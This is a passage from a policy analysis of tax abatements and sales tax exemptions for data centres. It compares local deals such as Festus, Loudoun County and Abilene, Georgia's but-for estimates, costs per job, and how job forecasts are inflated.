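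Some places have secured more in return. Liberty, a suburb of Kansas City, Missouri, approved $202.7 million in abatements over 25 years for the developer Metrobloks, which agreed to contribute $28 million, according to KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026). That is about 14 per cent of the abatement.

Google's deal with Montgomery County, Missouri, is much larger. KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026) reports that Google could spend up to $87.5 billion on equipment over the life of the project. ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commissioner defends Google data center amid pushback, concerns* (2026) gives an estimated saving in equipment tax of $1.62 billion to $2.19 billion over 25 years. The local radio station KRCU (2026) described payments of about $10 million a year to the county's communities.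 If Google made these payments for all 25 years, they would total 11 to 15 per cent of the estimated tax saving.

### Festus and the value of the early years

CRG, the developer in Festus, a small city south of St. Louis, would pay its $40 million over ten years, at $3 million a year for the first five and $5 million a year for the next five. At a 4 per cent discount rate, these payments are worth about $31.7 million today.

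In return, the city agreed to support CRG's application to the Jefferson County Port Authority for equipment tax relief, according to The Leader, a local newspaper. Missouri port authorities can take title to equipment much as cities do under Chapter 100. The data centre would pay no equipment tax in years 1 to 5, then PILOTs of 5 per cent of the normal tax in years 6 to 15 and 25 per cent in years 16 to 25. The community payments stop after year 10, so in years 11 to 15 the host would receive 5 per cent of the normal equipment tax and nothing from CRG to make up for the rest.

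The timing of an abatement matters because servers lose value quickly. If an assessor values a server at 80 per cent of its cost in its first year, then at 60, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, two-thirds of its lifetime tax falls due in the first two years. If the owner never replaced the original servers, a full five-year abatement would cancel nearly all the equipment tax the host could have collected.

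Replacing the servers restarts this cycle. Jefferson Review's *Festus Begins Talks on Community Agreement for Proposed Data Center* reports that Steve Etcher, a consultant to the city, called the resulting tax revenue a "roller coaster". The table below shows the effect of the Festus schedule if the operator spends the same amount on new servers every five years. Amounts are scaled so that the full tax on the first set is worth 100 today, and later amounts are discounted at 4 per cent.

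| Years | Full equipment tax | PILOT rate | What the host receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 6–10 | 82 | 5% | 4 |
| 11–15 | 68 | 5% | 3 |
| 16–20 | 56 | 25% | 14 |
| 21–25 | 46 | 25% | 11 |
| Total | 351 | | 33 |

The host would receive about 9 per cent of the full equipment tax, and three-quarters of that would arrive after year 15. If the operator left after ten years, the host would have received about 2 per cent. The host therefore relies on payments from the most distant and uncertain years, when the building may be obsolete.

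Festus expects revenue beyond the equipment tax. The Leader's *Council OKs data center agreement* reports the figures city attorney Brian Malone gave the council. CRG will not seek an abatement on the land and buildings, and the taxing districts would receive a combined $800 million in property taxes and PILOTs over 25 years. The city's utility tax would bring in $8 million a year at first and $22 million a year from 2031. Malone put the total at $1.3 billion, which implies about $455 million from the utility tax, more than ten times the community payments.

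The most valuable term for the city may therefore be that CRG gets no cap on the utility tax. But that revenue depends on the data centre buying power from the utility. Local officials asked Etcher what would happen if federal rules required data centres to supply their own power. He said he would need to look into it, but long-term power contracts should keep the revenue stable in the near term.

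CRG's founder, Bob Clark, said the company had committed to going ahead in Festus without tax abatement, according to Jefferson Review's *CRG Makes Economic Case for Festus Data Center in Packed Press Conference*. He may have meant only the tax on land and buildings. If he meant all abatements, the $31.7 million should be compared with the full equipment tax, most of which the city agreed to support giving up in return. Malone pointed out that CRG could build a data centre even if the council rejected the agreement, but that the environmental restrictions and the home buyout programme would then not apply. The formula leaves out the value of those protections.

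### Warrenton, Marysville and El Paso

The Warren County Record (2026) reported that Warrenton's aldermen approved a 75 per cent tax abatement on equipment for Crusoe, an AI data centre company. Crusoe expects to spend about $8.4 billion on the first equipment and a similar amount every six years to replace it. It would pay 25 per cent of the normal tax on this equipment as a payment in lieu from the start, so the host would collect revenue while the first servers are most valuable. The abatement lasts 15 years, with a possible extension to 20, and does not cover land and buildings. Crusoe's separate payment of $30 million to the county's emergency services board depends partly on the state approving a sales tax exemption, which would reduce state revenue.

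Marysville, Ohio, gives each new building a full exemption from real property tax for 15 years. Ohio no longer taxes most business equipment, so the exemption covers most of the property tax the project would otherwise owe. The developer makes a payment in lieu of taxes, estimated at $1.2 million a year plus adjustments, on a project of about $1 billion. The base payments would total $18 million over 15 years.

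El Paso, Texas, rebates 80 per cent of the city property tax on Meta's data centre. Each phase gets up to ten years of relief, and the full arrangement can run for 35 years. The city and county incentives together are worth around $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million if Meta builds every phase. To keep the incentives, Meta must invest at least $800 million and maintain 50 jobs. The city is also paying for roads, which NJEDA says cost $12.5 million, and this should be subtracted from what the city gains.

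### Who within the host gains or loses

A deal can benefit a city government while leaving schools and other local districts worse off. In Festus, the city would receive $89 million, or about 11 per cent, of the projected $800 million in property taxes and payments in lieu. Most of the rest would go to schools and other districts. An abatement reduces revenue for nearly all of them, but CRG's $40 million in community payments goes only to the city. If the city's share of the abated tax is also 11 per cent, the $40 million would cover its losses from an abatement of about $360 million. The other districts would lose the remaining $320 million.

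Under Missouri law, Warrenton's ambulance and fire districts can choose to receive 100 per cent of the tax they would otherwise have lost, while the school district gets the standard 25 per cent plus a single contribution of $100,000. The Warren County Record reported the abatement in the same week that it reported a $750,000 operating deficit at the schools. According to City of Linn Valley's *What other communities have experienced*, Meta's project in DeKalb allowed the county to lower its tax rate, but the park district said it had missed out on more than $1 million because of the company's 20-year abatement.

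St. Louis shows how much schools can gain without an abatement. The developer has promised not to seek any tax relief. *Toplines on Project Conditions, Components and Benefits*, a project summary, forecasts $206.3 million for the city's public schools over ten years, mainly from tax on equipment. That is more than ten times the developer's contribution of almost $16 million.

A school district may not keep all the new tax revenue from a data centre. Many states calculate how much a district needs, subtract what it should be able to raise locally, and pay the difference. When a data centre adds to the local tax base, the state's payment falls. Suppose a state expects districts to raise 0.5 per cent of their taxable property value, and a data centre adds $500 million to that value. The district's aid falls by $2.5 million a year. If the district's tax rate is 1 per cent, it collects $5 million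 a year from the data centre but is only $2.5 million better off.

If the state counts abated property at its full value when it calculates aid, the district loses $2.5 million in aid and collects no tax to replace it. If the state leaves the property out, the district's aid does not change, so the abatement costs the district $2.5 million rather than $5 million, and state taxpayers bear the rest. PILOTs and donations may not count in the calculation, in which case a district could keep all of the money. The rules differ between states, and some places receive so little aid that they have almost none to lose. A school board should ask how the state would treat each payment before it supports a deal. The answer matters because schools often receive the largest share of property tax. In rural West Virginia, they receive about 58.7 per cent of the regular levy, according to the West Virginia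 State Treasurer's Office.

### When the forecast meets the assessor

The totals above are forecasts, and the tax a host collects depends on the assessor's valuation of the property. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* gives reasons for optimism and caution. A University of Georgia study combined four campuses around Atlanta into one representative project and found that it generated about 4.8 times as much tax as local governments had abated. The ratio for Cedar Rapids is less than two, so its rebate is generous by comparison.

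Fulton County values a four-building QTS campus at about $223 million, although the company has called it a multibillion-dollar investment. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, argues that assessors ignore the values developers quote when applying for tax breaks. The county's chief appraiser says its commercial assessments meet state standards. The gap may also exist because a campus takes years to fill with equipment. In nearby Fayette County, another multibillion-dollar QTS project pays only $1.2 million a year in property taxes, and the head of the local development authority expects the benefits to begin in 2027 or 2028.

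A host can rely less on forecasts by asking for a guaranteed minimum, as Mount Pleasant did. It can also keep its freedom to change the tax rate. Prince William County, Virginia, raised its rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 per $100 of value, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). A host that has promised a fixed abatement for 25 years would gain much less from a higher rate.

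### Loudoun County

The best evidence that data centres can transform a host's finances comes from Loudoun County, Virginia. The county taxes data centre equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, about five times its rate for homes. *Workloads Watts Where They Land Data Center Shifts* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by the county's head of economic development, reported that data centres supplied 38 per cent of general fund revenue from less than 3 per cent of the land. By October 2026 they supplied almost 40 per cent of the county's tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). The Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, puts the figure at 45 per cent because it counts only local taxes (*FY 2027 Budget Overview*, 2026).

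Loudoun expected about $1.2 billion from data centres in 2026. The money has helped it build 32 schools and cut its real estate tax rate by 48 cents per $100 over 13 years, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's real estate tax bill would still increase by about $141 under the latest budget because house prices had risen, although a cut in the tax on cars would offset this.

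Loudoun's success is a good argument for hosting data centres but a weak one for abating their property tax, since the county made so much money by taxing their equipment. Its success is also hard to copy because it had dense fibre-optic networks from the 1990s that the companies wanted to be near. The county also benefits from a sales tax exemption that costs the state far more than it costs Loudoun. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data centre company Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such arrangements move revenue from state sales tax to local property tax.

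Loudoun County now depends on an industry whose investment it cannot control. Data centres supplied 69 per cent of the growth in tax revenue in the 2027 budget, according to the Loudoun Coalition. They pay less tax as their equipment ages, so the county has needed to keep approving new ones to maintain its revenue. Many residents no longer want them. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them.

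Even a delay in equipment upgrades can leave a host with less revenue than it forecast. Loudoun once overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded more slowly than it expected, mainly because of problems with the power grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The next year's forecast was too low. The county has since created a reserve fund, which officials first proposed at just over $70 million, enough to cover a forecasting error of about 6 per cent of the 2026 revenue. If that revenue fell permanently by one-fifth, the county would have to close a gap of about $240 million every year with higher taxes or spending cuts.

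Loudoun has begun to fund more of its construction with this money instead of borrowing. Local taxes will pay for $1.25 billion of its latest six-year building programme, up from $903 million in the programme two years earlier. This is a safer use of uncertain revenue than permanent tax cuts or new staff, because the county can postpone a building if the money does not arrive.

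## Would the data centre have come without the tax break?

Nobody outside QTS knows whether the company would have built in Cedar Rapids without its tax rebate. For a whole tax programme, however, researchers can sometimes estimate the but-for share, which is the share of investment that would not have come without the incentive. Most such evidence for data centres concerns state sales tax exemptions rather than local abatements.

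Suppose ten companies build data centres in a state, and each saves $10 million through a sales tax exemption. If the but-for share is 30 per cent, three of them came because of the exemption and seven would have come anyway. The state loses no sales tax on the three, because without the exemption they would have bought their servers for a site somewhere else. On the other seven it gives up $70 million and gets nothing for it. In general:

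Net gain = sR − (1 − s)F

Here s is the but-for share, F is the tax that the exemption cancels, and R is the other state tax that all the data centres generate, for instance from their workers' incomes. The state loses all of F if s is zero, and loses nothing and gains R if s is one. The formula leaves out public costs and local property tax. A state can find F and estimate R from its records, but it can't work out s from them because tax returns don't record why a company chose its site.

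### Georgia's two estimates

Georgia has exempted data centre equipment and some construction materials from sales tax since 2018. The state's auditors have twice commissioned the University of Georgia to evaluate the exemption. The first study, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Hardee, Hill and Shepherd, 2022), used a figure of 90 per cent for the share of data centre activity that would not have come without the exemption. The second, published under the same title (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), put that share at 30 per cent.

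Nobody had measured the first figure, so the two figures don't show that the exemption lost most of its power in three years. So few taxpayers had used the exemption by 2022 that confidentiality rules kept the researchers from using their data. The researchers relied on company websites, press releases and interviews, and modelled a hypothetical $800 million data centre with 50 staff. They took the but-for share from Virginia, where JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) had estimated that a similar exemption induced "up to 90 percent" of the activity at the data centres using it. Industry contacts also told them that the lack of an incentive can "kill the deal".

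Virginia's figure was itself an indirect estimate. The analysts calculated that the exemption was worth 21 per cent of the data centres' operating costs over 20 years. They then used a scale by the economist Timothy Bartik, on which larger incentives have larger effects, to estimate the share of data centres that would not have come without the exemption. JLARC warned that the method ignored other reasons for choosing a site and that nobody can verify executives' motives. The one-page summary that Georgia's legislators received, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2022), omitted these warnings and the words "up to". It reported that 90 per cent of the state's large data centres would not be there without the exemption.

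By 2025 the researchers had much better data. Georgia's revenue department gave them information on 34 data centres that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and a commercial database covered every data centre in the country, including those under construction or only announced. The researchers used these to build a fixed-effects model, which follows the same places over time so that permanent differences between them, such as climate, do not distort the result. The model also accounted for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers.

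The 30 per cent estimate is better evidence than a borrowed number, but it is still rough. The researchers measured data centre activity by employment, which they had to estimate from floor space. Their model also cannot fully separate the effect of the exemption from that of other changes at about the same time, such as a surge in demand for sites around Atlanta. Justice and Shepherd considered other methods but lacked the data for them, and they give no margin of error for the estimate.

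The auditors then misreported the result. Their December 2025 summary credited the exemption with all 28,350 construction-related jobs and all 5,471 operations jobs in the study, as if no data centre would have come without it. In January 2026 they cut both figures to 30 per cent of their original values. GPB (2026), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that they gave no explanation for the error.

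### What did each job cost?

The corrected summary, Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), puts the cost at $42,646 per job. The calculation starts with the $474.2 million in state tax that Georgia gave up in the 2025 fiscal year. The activity attributed to the exemption returned $34.6 million in tax from construction and $6.9 million from operations, or $41.5 million in total. That leaves a net cost of $432.7 million. The auditors attributed 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs to the exemption, 10,146 in all:

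$432.7 million ÷ 10,146 = about $42,650 per job

However, 84 per cent of those jobs are in construction. Dividing the same cost by the operations jobs alone gives a very different figure:

$432.7 million ÷ 1,641 = about $264,000 per job

The lower figure is the cost of supporting an average job for one year, usually on a building site. It doesn't cover a permanent job, because the state will give up more tax next year when companies buy more servers. The higher figure is closer to what residents may expect when a developer promises jobs, but it gives no value to a year of construction work. It also counts the tax given up on equipment in buildings that have barely opened as a cost of the operations jobs. Still, $264,000 is a lot to give up in a year for a job that pays about $90,000 on average.

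Most of the operations jobs are outside data centres, including jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. Justice and Shepherd projected that Georgia's data centres would employ 1,873 people in 2025. Thirty per cent of that is about 560, which would put the cost at roughly $770,000 for each job inside a data centre.

All these figures overstate the cost in one respect. The auditors excluded the 70 per cent of jobs that would have existed without the tax break, but they counted the tax given up on every data centre, including the 30 per cent they estimated would not otherwise have been in Georgia to pay it. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge that whether the tax is forgone depends on the share of data centres that came because of the tax break.

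The formula above corrects for it. F is $474.2 million, and R is about $138 million, since $41.5 million is 30 per cent of R. At a but-for share of 30 per cent, Georgia's net loss is about $290 million, or $28,600 per job and $177,000 per operations job. At 90 per cent, the state would have gained about $77 million. The exemption breaks even at a share of about 77 per cent, which lies between the estimates in Georgia's two evaluations.

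Losing tax revenue might be acceptable if the exemption supported more jobs than public spending would. Justice and Shepherd estimated that if Georgia had collected the $474.2 million and spent it on schools, health care and other services, it would have supported 10,371 jobs, slightly more than the exemption did. But if the state could have collected only 70 per cent of that money, spending it would have supported about 7,300 jobs. On that assumption, the exemption supported more jobs in 2025, but it will keep doing so only if construction continues at the same pace.

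### How plausible is 30 per cent?

For incentives in general, 30 per cent would be high. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive them. He also found that many studies tend to overestimate the share. His range applies to incentives of typical size, but a data centre exemption can be unusually large, which is how his work could support both this range and Virginia's figure of up to 90 per cent.

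The table below applies the formula to Georgia's 2025 figures at each of these shares.

| But-for share | Source of the share | Georgia's net gain or loss | Loss per job | Loss per operations job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Hardee and colleagues | Gain of $77 million | None | None |
| 30% | Justice and Shepherd | Loss of $290 million | $28,600 | $177,000 |
| 25% | Top of Bartik's range | Loss of $321 million | $38,000 | $235,000 |
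| 2% | Bottom of Bartik's range | Loss of $462 million | $683,000 | $4.2 million |

Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, has become more cautious about how much the state's tax exemption matters. In 2019 it estimated that each $1 million of exempted tax supported 155 jobs, assuming that 90 per cent of the investment would not have come without the exemption. If that share were 30 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 52 jobs. In 2024 JLARC said it was impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption affected companies' decisions, though it thought some effect was likely. It then estimated that the exemption supported 84 jobs per $1 million and returned 48 cents of state revenue for each dollar given up. Georgia's 2025 figures work out at about 21 jobs per $1 million and 9 cents for each dollar.

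The share probably also varies with the type of data centre. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, found that state incentives equal about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres and 62 per cent in counties with colocation data centres. They conclude that companies choose sites for hyperscale data centres based on power, land and fibre-optic networks, not tax breaks. Subsidies may matter more to colocation companies, whose data centres bring smaller employment gains.

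These percentages measure the size of incentives, and a small incentive can still decide between two nearly identical sites. They also depend on what the incentive is compared with. JLARC estimated that a typical building costing $250 million to $325 million to build and equip would initially save $9 million to $15.5 million in sales tax, or roughly 4 to 5 per cent. The exemption looks larger over 20 years because it also covers replacement servers. The 62 per cent for colocation may be so high partly because tenants' servers can qualify for an exemption without counting as construction. Even so, a hyperscale company that can get power a year earlier in one state seems unlikely to give that up for a 2 per cent saving.

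### How much are states giving up?

Georgia's evaluators did not foresee how expensive the exemption would become. Hardee and colleagues forecast that it would cost the state $50.2 million in 2025, about a ninth of the later estimate of $474.2 million. In May 2025 Georgia expected to waive about $327 million for data centres in the 2026 fiscal year, but eight months later it raised the figure to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The $2.5 billion covers two exemption programmes and includes local tax, so it is not directly comparable with the $474.2 million. Texas also underestimated its costs, forecasting $130 million for 2025 when the actual figure exceeded $1 billion.

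Data centre operators in Virginia reported saving $1.94 billion through the state's sales and use tax exemption in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). They also reported 9,395 jobs, so the exemption was worth about $207,000 per job, including jobs that would have existed without it.

Many of the national figures come from Good Jobs First, a longstanding critic of these subsidies that compiles data from states' own reports. In April 2025 it found that at least ten states were each giving up more than $100 million a year, and about $3.1 billion between them, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). A year later it found that three states, Georgia, Virginia and Texas, each reported losing at least $1 billion a year. AutoInformed, citing the group's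 findings, reports that Georgia's exemptions are projected to cost the state's localities alone $1.1 billion in 2026.

Justice and Shepherd object that the 2025 report appears to assume a but-for share of zero, since it treats all the exempted tax as money the states would otherwise have collected. The criticism is reasonable, but even if the but-for share were 30 per cent everywhere, the $3.1 billion in losses would fall only to about $2.2 billion.

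*Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (Hardy, 2026) reports that Good Jobs First found 14 states that do not disclose how much revenue they lose. They include Iowa, where Cedar Rapids is located, and Missouri, where Festus and Warrenton are. Illinois stopped publishing an annual figure in the 2023 fiscal year, although the number of exempted projects rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024 (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). Good Jobs First also found that only 11 of the 36 states with data centre subsidies name the companies that benefit, according to Governing. Nobody can calculate an exemption's cost per job if the state does not publish the total. Residents of states that withhold the names also cannot find out whether a company offering their town a new fire station is saving millions in state tax.

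### Do states without exemptions lose projects?

The industry says tax breaks influence where data centres are built. Its trade group, the Data Center Coalition, says JLARC's 2024 study confirms that Virginia's exemption is effective in driving investment and jobs. That overstates JLARC's conclusion, but company representatives did tell JLARC in 2019 that the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. Donnellan (2026), in *End of tax breaks could redraw US data center map*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, also calls tax incentives a key factor in where large operators build.

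Companies have an interest in saying that they would not have come without a tax break, so their actions are better evidence. In Washington state, Yahoo and Microsoft stopped work on expansions after officials ruled that they did not qualify for an existing tax break, according to Raw Story's *How a tax break for data centers snowballed*. Yahoo warned that it might move its data centres to Oregon, which has no sales tax. Stopping construction is more convincing than writing to legislators, but it also puts pressure on them. The state then exempted data centres, so nobody found out whether the companies would have left. ProPublica found that the exemption cost Washington more than $117 million in 2023 and that Microsoft has received over 65 per cent of the savings since 2018.

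Apple's search for a site in 2009 is just as hard to interpret. Hardee and colleagues recount that Apple at first favoured North Carolina, then showed more interest in Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Perhaps the tax break won the project, or perhaps Apple used Virginia to get a better deal from the state it already preferred. Virginia concluded that the tax break had won the project, and it broadened its own exemption.

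A comparison of markets gives the industry some support. JLARC found that all the country's primary data centre markets, except those in California and northern New Jersey, were in states with an exemption or no sales tax. Those two were small for markets so close to Silicon Valley and New York's financial centre. But electricity makes up about three-quarters of a typical data centre's operating costs, and power in California is expensive. Two markets are too few to separate the effects of tax and power prices.

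Companies differ on how much incentives matter. In a survey of data centre owners by the builder Mortenson Construction, cited by Hardee and colleagues, only 3 per cent ranked tax credits and local incentives as the most important factor in choosing a site. In Virginia, company representatives put incentives among their top four factors. Both could be true, since companies usually consider incentives last, after drawing up a short list based on power, land and natural hazards. An exemption might then decide the choice between the finalists, but it could not get a state without enough power onto the list.

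The industry's claim may therefore be partly right for a single state but still be a poor defence of exemptions nationally. A state that drops its exemption while its neighbours keep theirs could lose some projects. If all states dropped their exemptions, companies would still need to put their data centres somewhere. The 30 per cent estimate for Georgia also depends on what surrounding states were offering.

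Some defenders of the exemptions reject the but-for test. Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, argues that exempting data centre equipment is good tax policy and that states repealing the exemptions are making a serious mistake. The usual reasoning is that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, because taxing a company's equipment taxes the same product twice. On that reasoning, the exemption would be right even if it attracted no data centres. But Georgia created its exemption to attract data centres and high-quality jobs, and made it available only above a minimum investment, so a small business buying one server doesn't qualify.

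Changes in state policy will provide better tests of whether tax breaks attract data centres. Bloomberg Government's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) reports that about two dozen of the 38 states with incentives were considering cutting them back in 2026. Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers at existing data centres in July, but this will show little about where companies choose to build, because they cannot easily move a finished data centre. Maine may be more informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Governor Janet Mills signed a law barring state tax incentives for data centres, but vetoed a moratorium that would have stopped a $550 million project at a closed mill in Jay. If developers keep choosing Maine, the industry's claim will look weaker.

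None of these estimates measures the effect of an individual county's abatement. Justice and Shepherd did not have enough data to calculate a but-for share for each county. That share could well be higher than 30 per cent, because a company that has settled on the Atlanta area may have several suitable counties and could choose between them based on a tax break. The chosen county might then be right that its abatement brought the data centre, even though the region would have had it anyway and could have collected the full tax.

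## How many permanent jobs are promised, and how many are found?

Any estimate of the cost per job depends on a count of the jobs, and a data centre usually has several counts. A press release gives a forecast. An economic impact study may use that forecast to project thousands of jobs across the region, while the contract commits the company to a much smaller minimum. After the building opens, the company may report how many people work there, and occasionally an outsider checks. These figures measure different things, so a gap between two of them doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, but residents who have heard only the largest figure are likely to be disappointed.

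### Abilene, Texas

Abilene, a west Texas city of more than 100,000 people, has the first campus of Stargate, an AI infrastructure venture by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. When President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, he said it would create more than 100,000 American jobs, and OpenAI said hundreds of thousands. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Bloomberg News (2025) that the company expected hundreds of thousands of construction jobs. City documents seen by Bloomberg required the Abilene project to create at least 57 full-time jobs, paying an average of $57,600.

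The number 57 dates from a much smaller project. Lancium, the energy technology company that owns the campus, announced that project in December 2021 as a $2.4 billion investment over 20 years, according to Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021). The first phase was to have about 100,000 square feet of electrical equipment and servers, and Lancium's technology at the time served Bitcoin mining. The plan has since grown to eight buildings totalling 4 million square feet, which Crusoe is developing for Oracle.

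Press accounts differ on the law behind the minimum, but it is probably Chapter 312 of the Texas tax code, the Texas Legislature's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act*, under which cities and counties grant abatements. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency, referred to Chapter 312 when it described the deals in its entry for a state award, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). Quartz attributes the minimum to Chapter 313, under which each job had to provide at least 1,600 hours of work a year, health cover, and 110 per cent of the county's average manufacturing wage. But the state's template for a Chapter 313 deal, the Texas Comptroller's *Agreement for Limitation on Appraised Value*, is a contract between a company and a school district. If the minimum does come from a Chapter 312 agreement, residents can't assume that the 57 jobs carry Chapter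 313's guarantees on hours and health cover.

The minimum may also have risen. The city and county amended their agreements in 2025 to reflect the larger campus, including its additional jobs. The Texas Observer, in an article critical of the project, puts the number of promised permanent jobs at 357. That equals the original 57 plus 50 for each of the six buildings added later, though this may be a coincidence. Quartz still gave the figure as 57 in 2026.

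Local forecasts have since risen well above 57. The Development Corporation of Abilene first expected 100 direct jobs from the first two buildings. Its May 2025 fact sheet, *Project Radiance*, raised the forecast to 400 for all eight. The agency described its targets for the site as conservative. In March 2026, Pitcock, an Oracle executive, wrote in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that an AI data centre typically employs more than 1,000 people per site as its operations grow.

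| Date | Jobs | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 57 | Forecast for Lancium's smaller campus |
| January 2025 | At least 57 | Minimum in the city's documents |
| January 2025 | 100 or more | Forecast for the first phase |
| February 2025 | 2,350 | Modelled jobs across the whole Abilene area |
| May 2025 | 400 | Forecast of direct jobs in eight buildings |
| March 2026 | More than 1,000 | Oracle's typical site, not Abilene in particular |

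Oracle's figure is more plausible than the others make it seem. Virginia's data centres have about one worker for every 5,000 square feet, which would mean 800 people in Abilene. Roughly half of those Virginia workers are contractors, so if the agency's 400 direct jobs leave out contractors, its forecast could be consistent with a total of 800. But staffing varies widely between sites. The Nevada Independent's *Do data centers create few permanent jobs?* reports that Vantage Data Centers forecast only 73 permanent jobs over a decade at a data centre of 1.1 million square feet near Reno. That is one job for every 15,000 square feet, and at that rate Abilene would have about 270.

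None of the figures in the table is a count of people at work. Pitcock wrote that the Abilene site was already operating but gave no headcount. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *2025 DCOA Annual Report* lists 463 jobs "created" in the 2025 fiscal year by all the companies the agency worked with. That total may include jobs nobody holds yet, because the agency also writes that one new arrival, the supply company Wesco, "will create" 107.

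### How a model turns a few jobs into thousands

The table's figure of 2,350 jobs comes from *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), a study by The Perryman Group, a Texas economics consultancy. Like most such studies, it uses an input-output model, which is built around a table of what each industry buys from every other.

Suppose a data centre employs 50 people and pays local businesses $10 million a year for repairs, security and other services. Those businesses buy supplies from other local businesses, which economists call the indirect effect. Their workers also spend their wages in local shops, which is the induced effect. If 40 cents of every dollar stays in the local economy in each round of spending, the original $10 million leads to another $4 million, then $1.6 million, and so on, for a total of about $16.7 million. If local businesses employ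 one person for every $100,000 of sales, the model adds about 167 jobs to the data centre's 50.

A full model makes the same calculation for every industry at once:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here f is the new spending in each industry, and A is the amount each industry buys locally from the others per dollar of its own output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. x is the total output in each industry, which economists convert to jobs using the number of workers per dollar of output. To include the induced effect, they treat households as another industry that sells labour and buys goods such as groceries.

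A data centre can therefore have a very large job multiplier simply because it has few staff. In the example, each direct job appears to create more than three others, but those other jobs come from the $10 million in spending. If the data centre replaced half its staff with machines and spent the same amount locally, the multiplier would rise.

The Perryman Group's total for Abilene is almost six times the development agency's forecast of 400 direct jobs. The consultants counted jobs in supplying the campus with power, which they say makes the knock-on effects much larger than at an ordinary data centre. They left out purchases that the project would probably make outside the area, which is important because most data centre spending is on equipment from elsewhere.

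The model's other limitation, which is harder to fix, is that it counts all the jobs connected with the project without deducting jobs that disappear as a result. If an electrician leaves a local hospital to work at the data centre, the model counts the new job but not the hospital's vacancy. Standard input-output models assume that the area has enough spare workers and housing to meet any new demand at current prices. The Perryman Group forecast that Abilene would gain 6,827 private sector jobs between 2024 and 2029 without the campus, then added 2,354 for the campus to reach 9,181. This assumes that no other local employer would lose jobs because of the campus.

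Abilene was short of about 5,600 homes before construction began, and average monthly rents then rose by $1,000 in a year, according to TIME reporting cited by Quartz. Employers may struggle to recruit where workers can't afford to live. To estimate the net change in jobs, researchers have to compare places that gained data centres with similar places that didn't.

The Perryman Group's figure of 34.5 per cent is an increase in the number of jobs Abilene would gain over five years, not in the total number of jobs in the city.

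The construction figures are even harder to interpret because each counts something different. The study's total is 31,050 job-years, each equal to one person working for a year. That could mean 31,050 people working for one year or 3,105 working for ten, and it includes jobs at suppliers and shops as well as on the building site. The development agency expected nearly 5,000 construction workers on site at the busiest time. Pitcock's figure of more than 8,000 covers everyone who had worked on the project up to March 2026. All three figures could be accurate, but an announcement that called each of them "jobs" would make the same project seem to employ very different numbers of people.

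### What the contracts require

Seven of the ten agreements collected by the Federation of American Scientists mention employment. The exceptions are those for DeKalb, Festus and Frederick County.

| Host | Job term | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids | At least 15 employees in each phase | No specific penalty described; yearly report on staff and wages |
| El Paso | 50 full-time employees | Smaller tax rebate |
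| Warrenton | 70 jobs over two phases, averaging at least $100,000 a year | Higher payments in lieu of taxes |
| St. Louis (terms not final) | About 200 permanent jobs | A penalty payment fixed in advance |
| Marysville | About 50 full-time jobs and a $4 million payroll by the end of 2036 | Nothing, because these are estimates |
| Pima County | Projected jobs and average wage | Nothing, because these are projections |
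| Lancaster | 150 or 300 expected jobs, depending on the source | No required number |

The Federation of American Scientists' summary says that none of the agreements has a binding employment requirement. This is too sweeping, because its own entries describe financial penalties in three places. It may have meant that no developer has a direct duty to hire anyone. In El Paso, Meta could employ 30 people and accept a smaller rebate. Even so, a condition that costs the company money is different from a projection. El Paso is the firmest example, because the other two entries are not based on signed contracts.

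Columbia Law School reports 300 full-time jobs for Lancaster, while the Federation of American Scientists reports 150. The figures would be consistent if 150 covered only one of the two campuses, but neither organisation says so. The Federation of American Scientists took its figure from the agreement's background section, which describes the project. The agreement sets no minimum number of jobs, so the city would have little basis for a complaint if the campuses opened with 100 staff.

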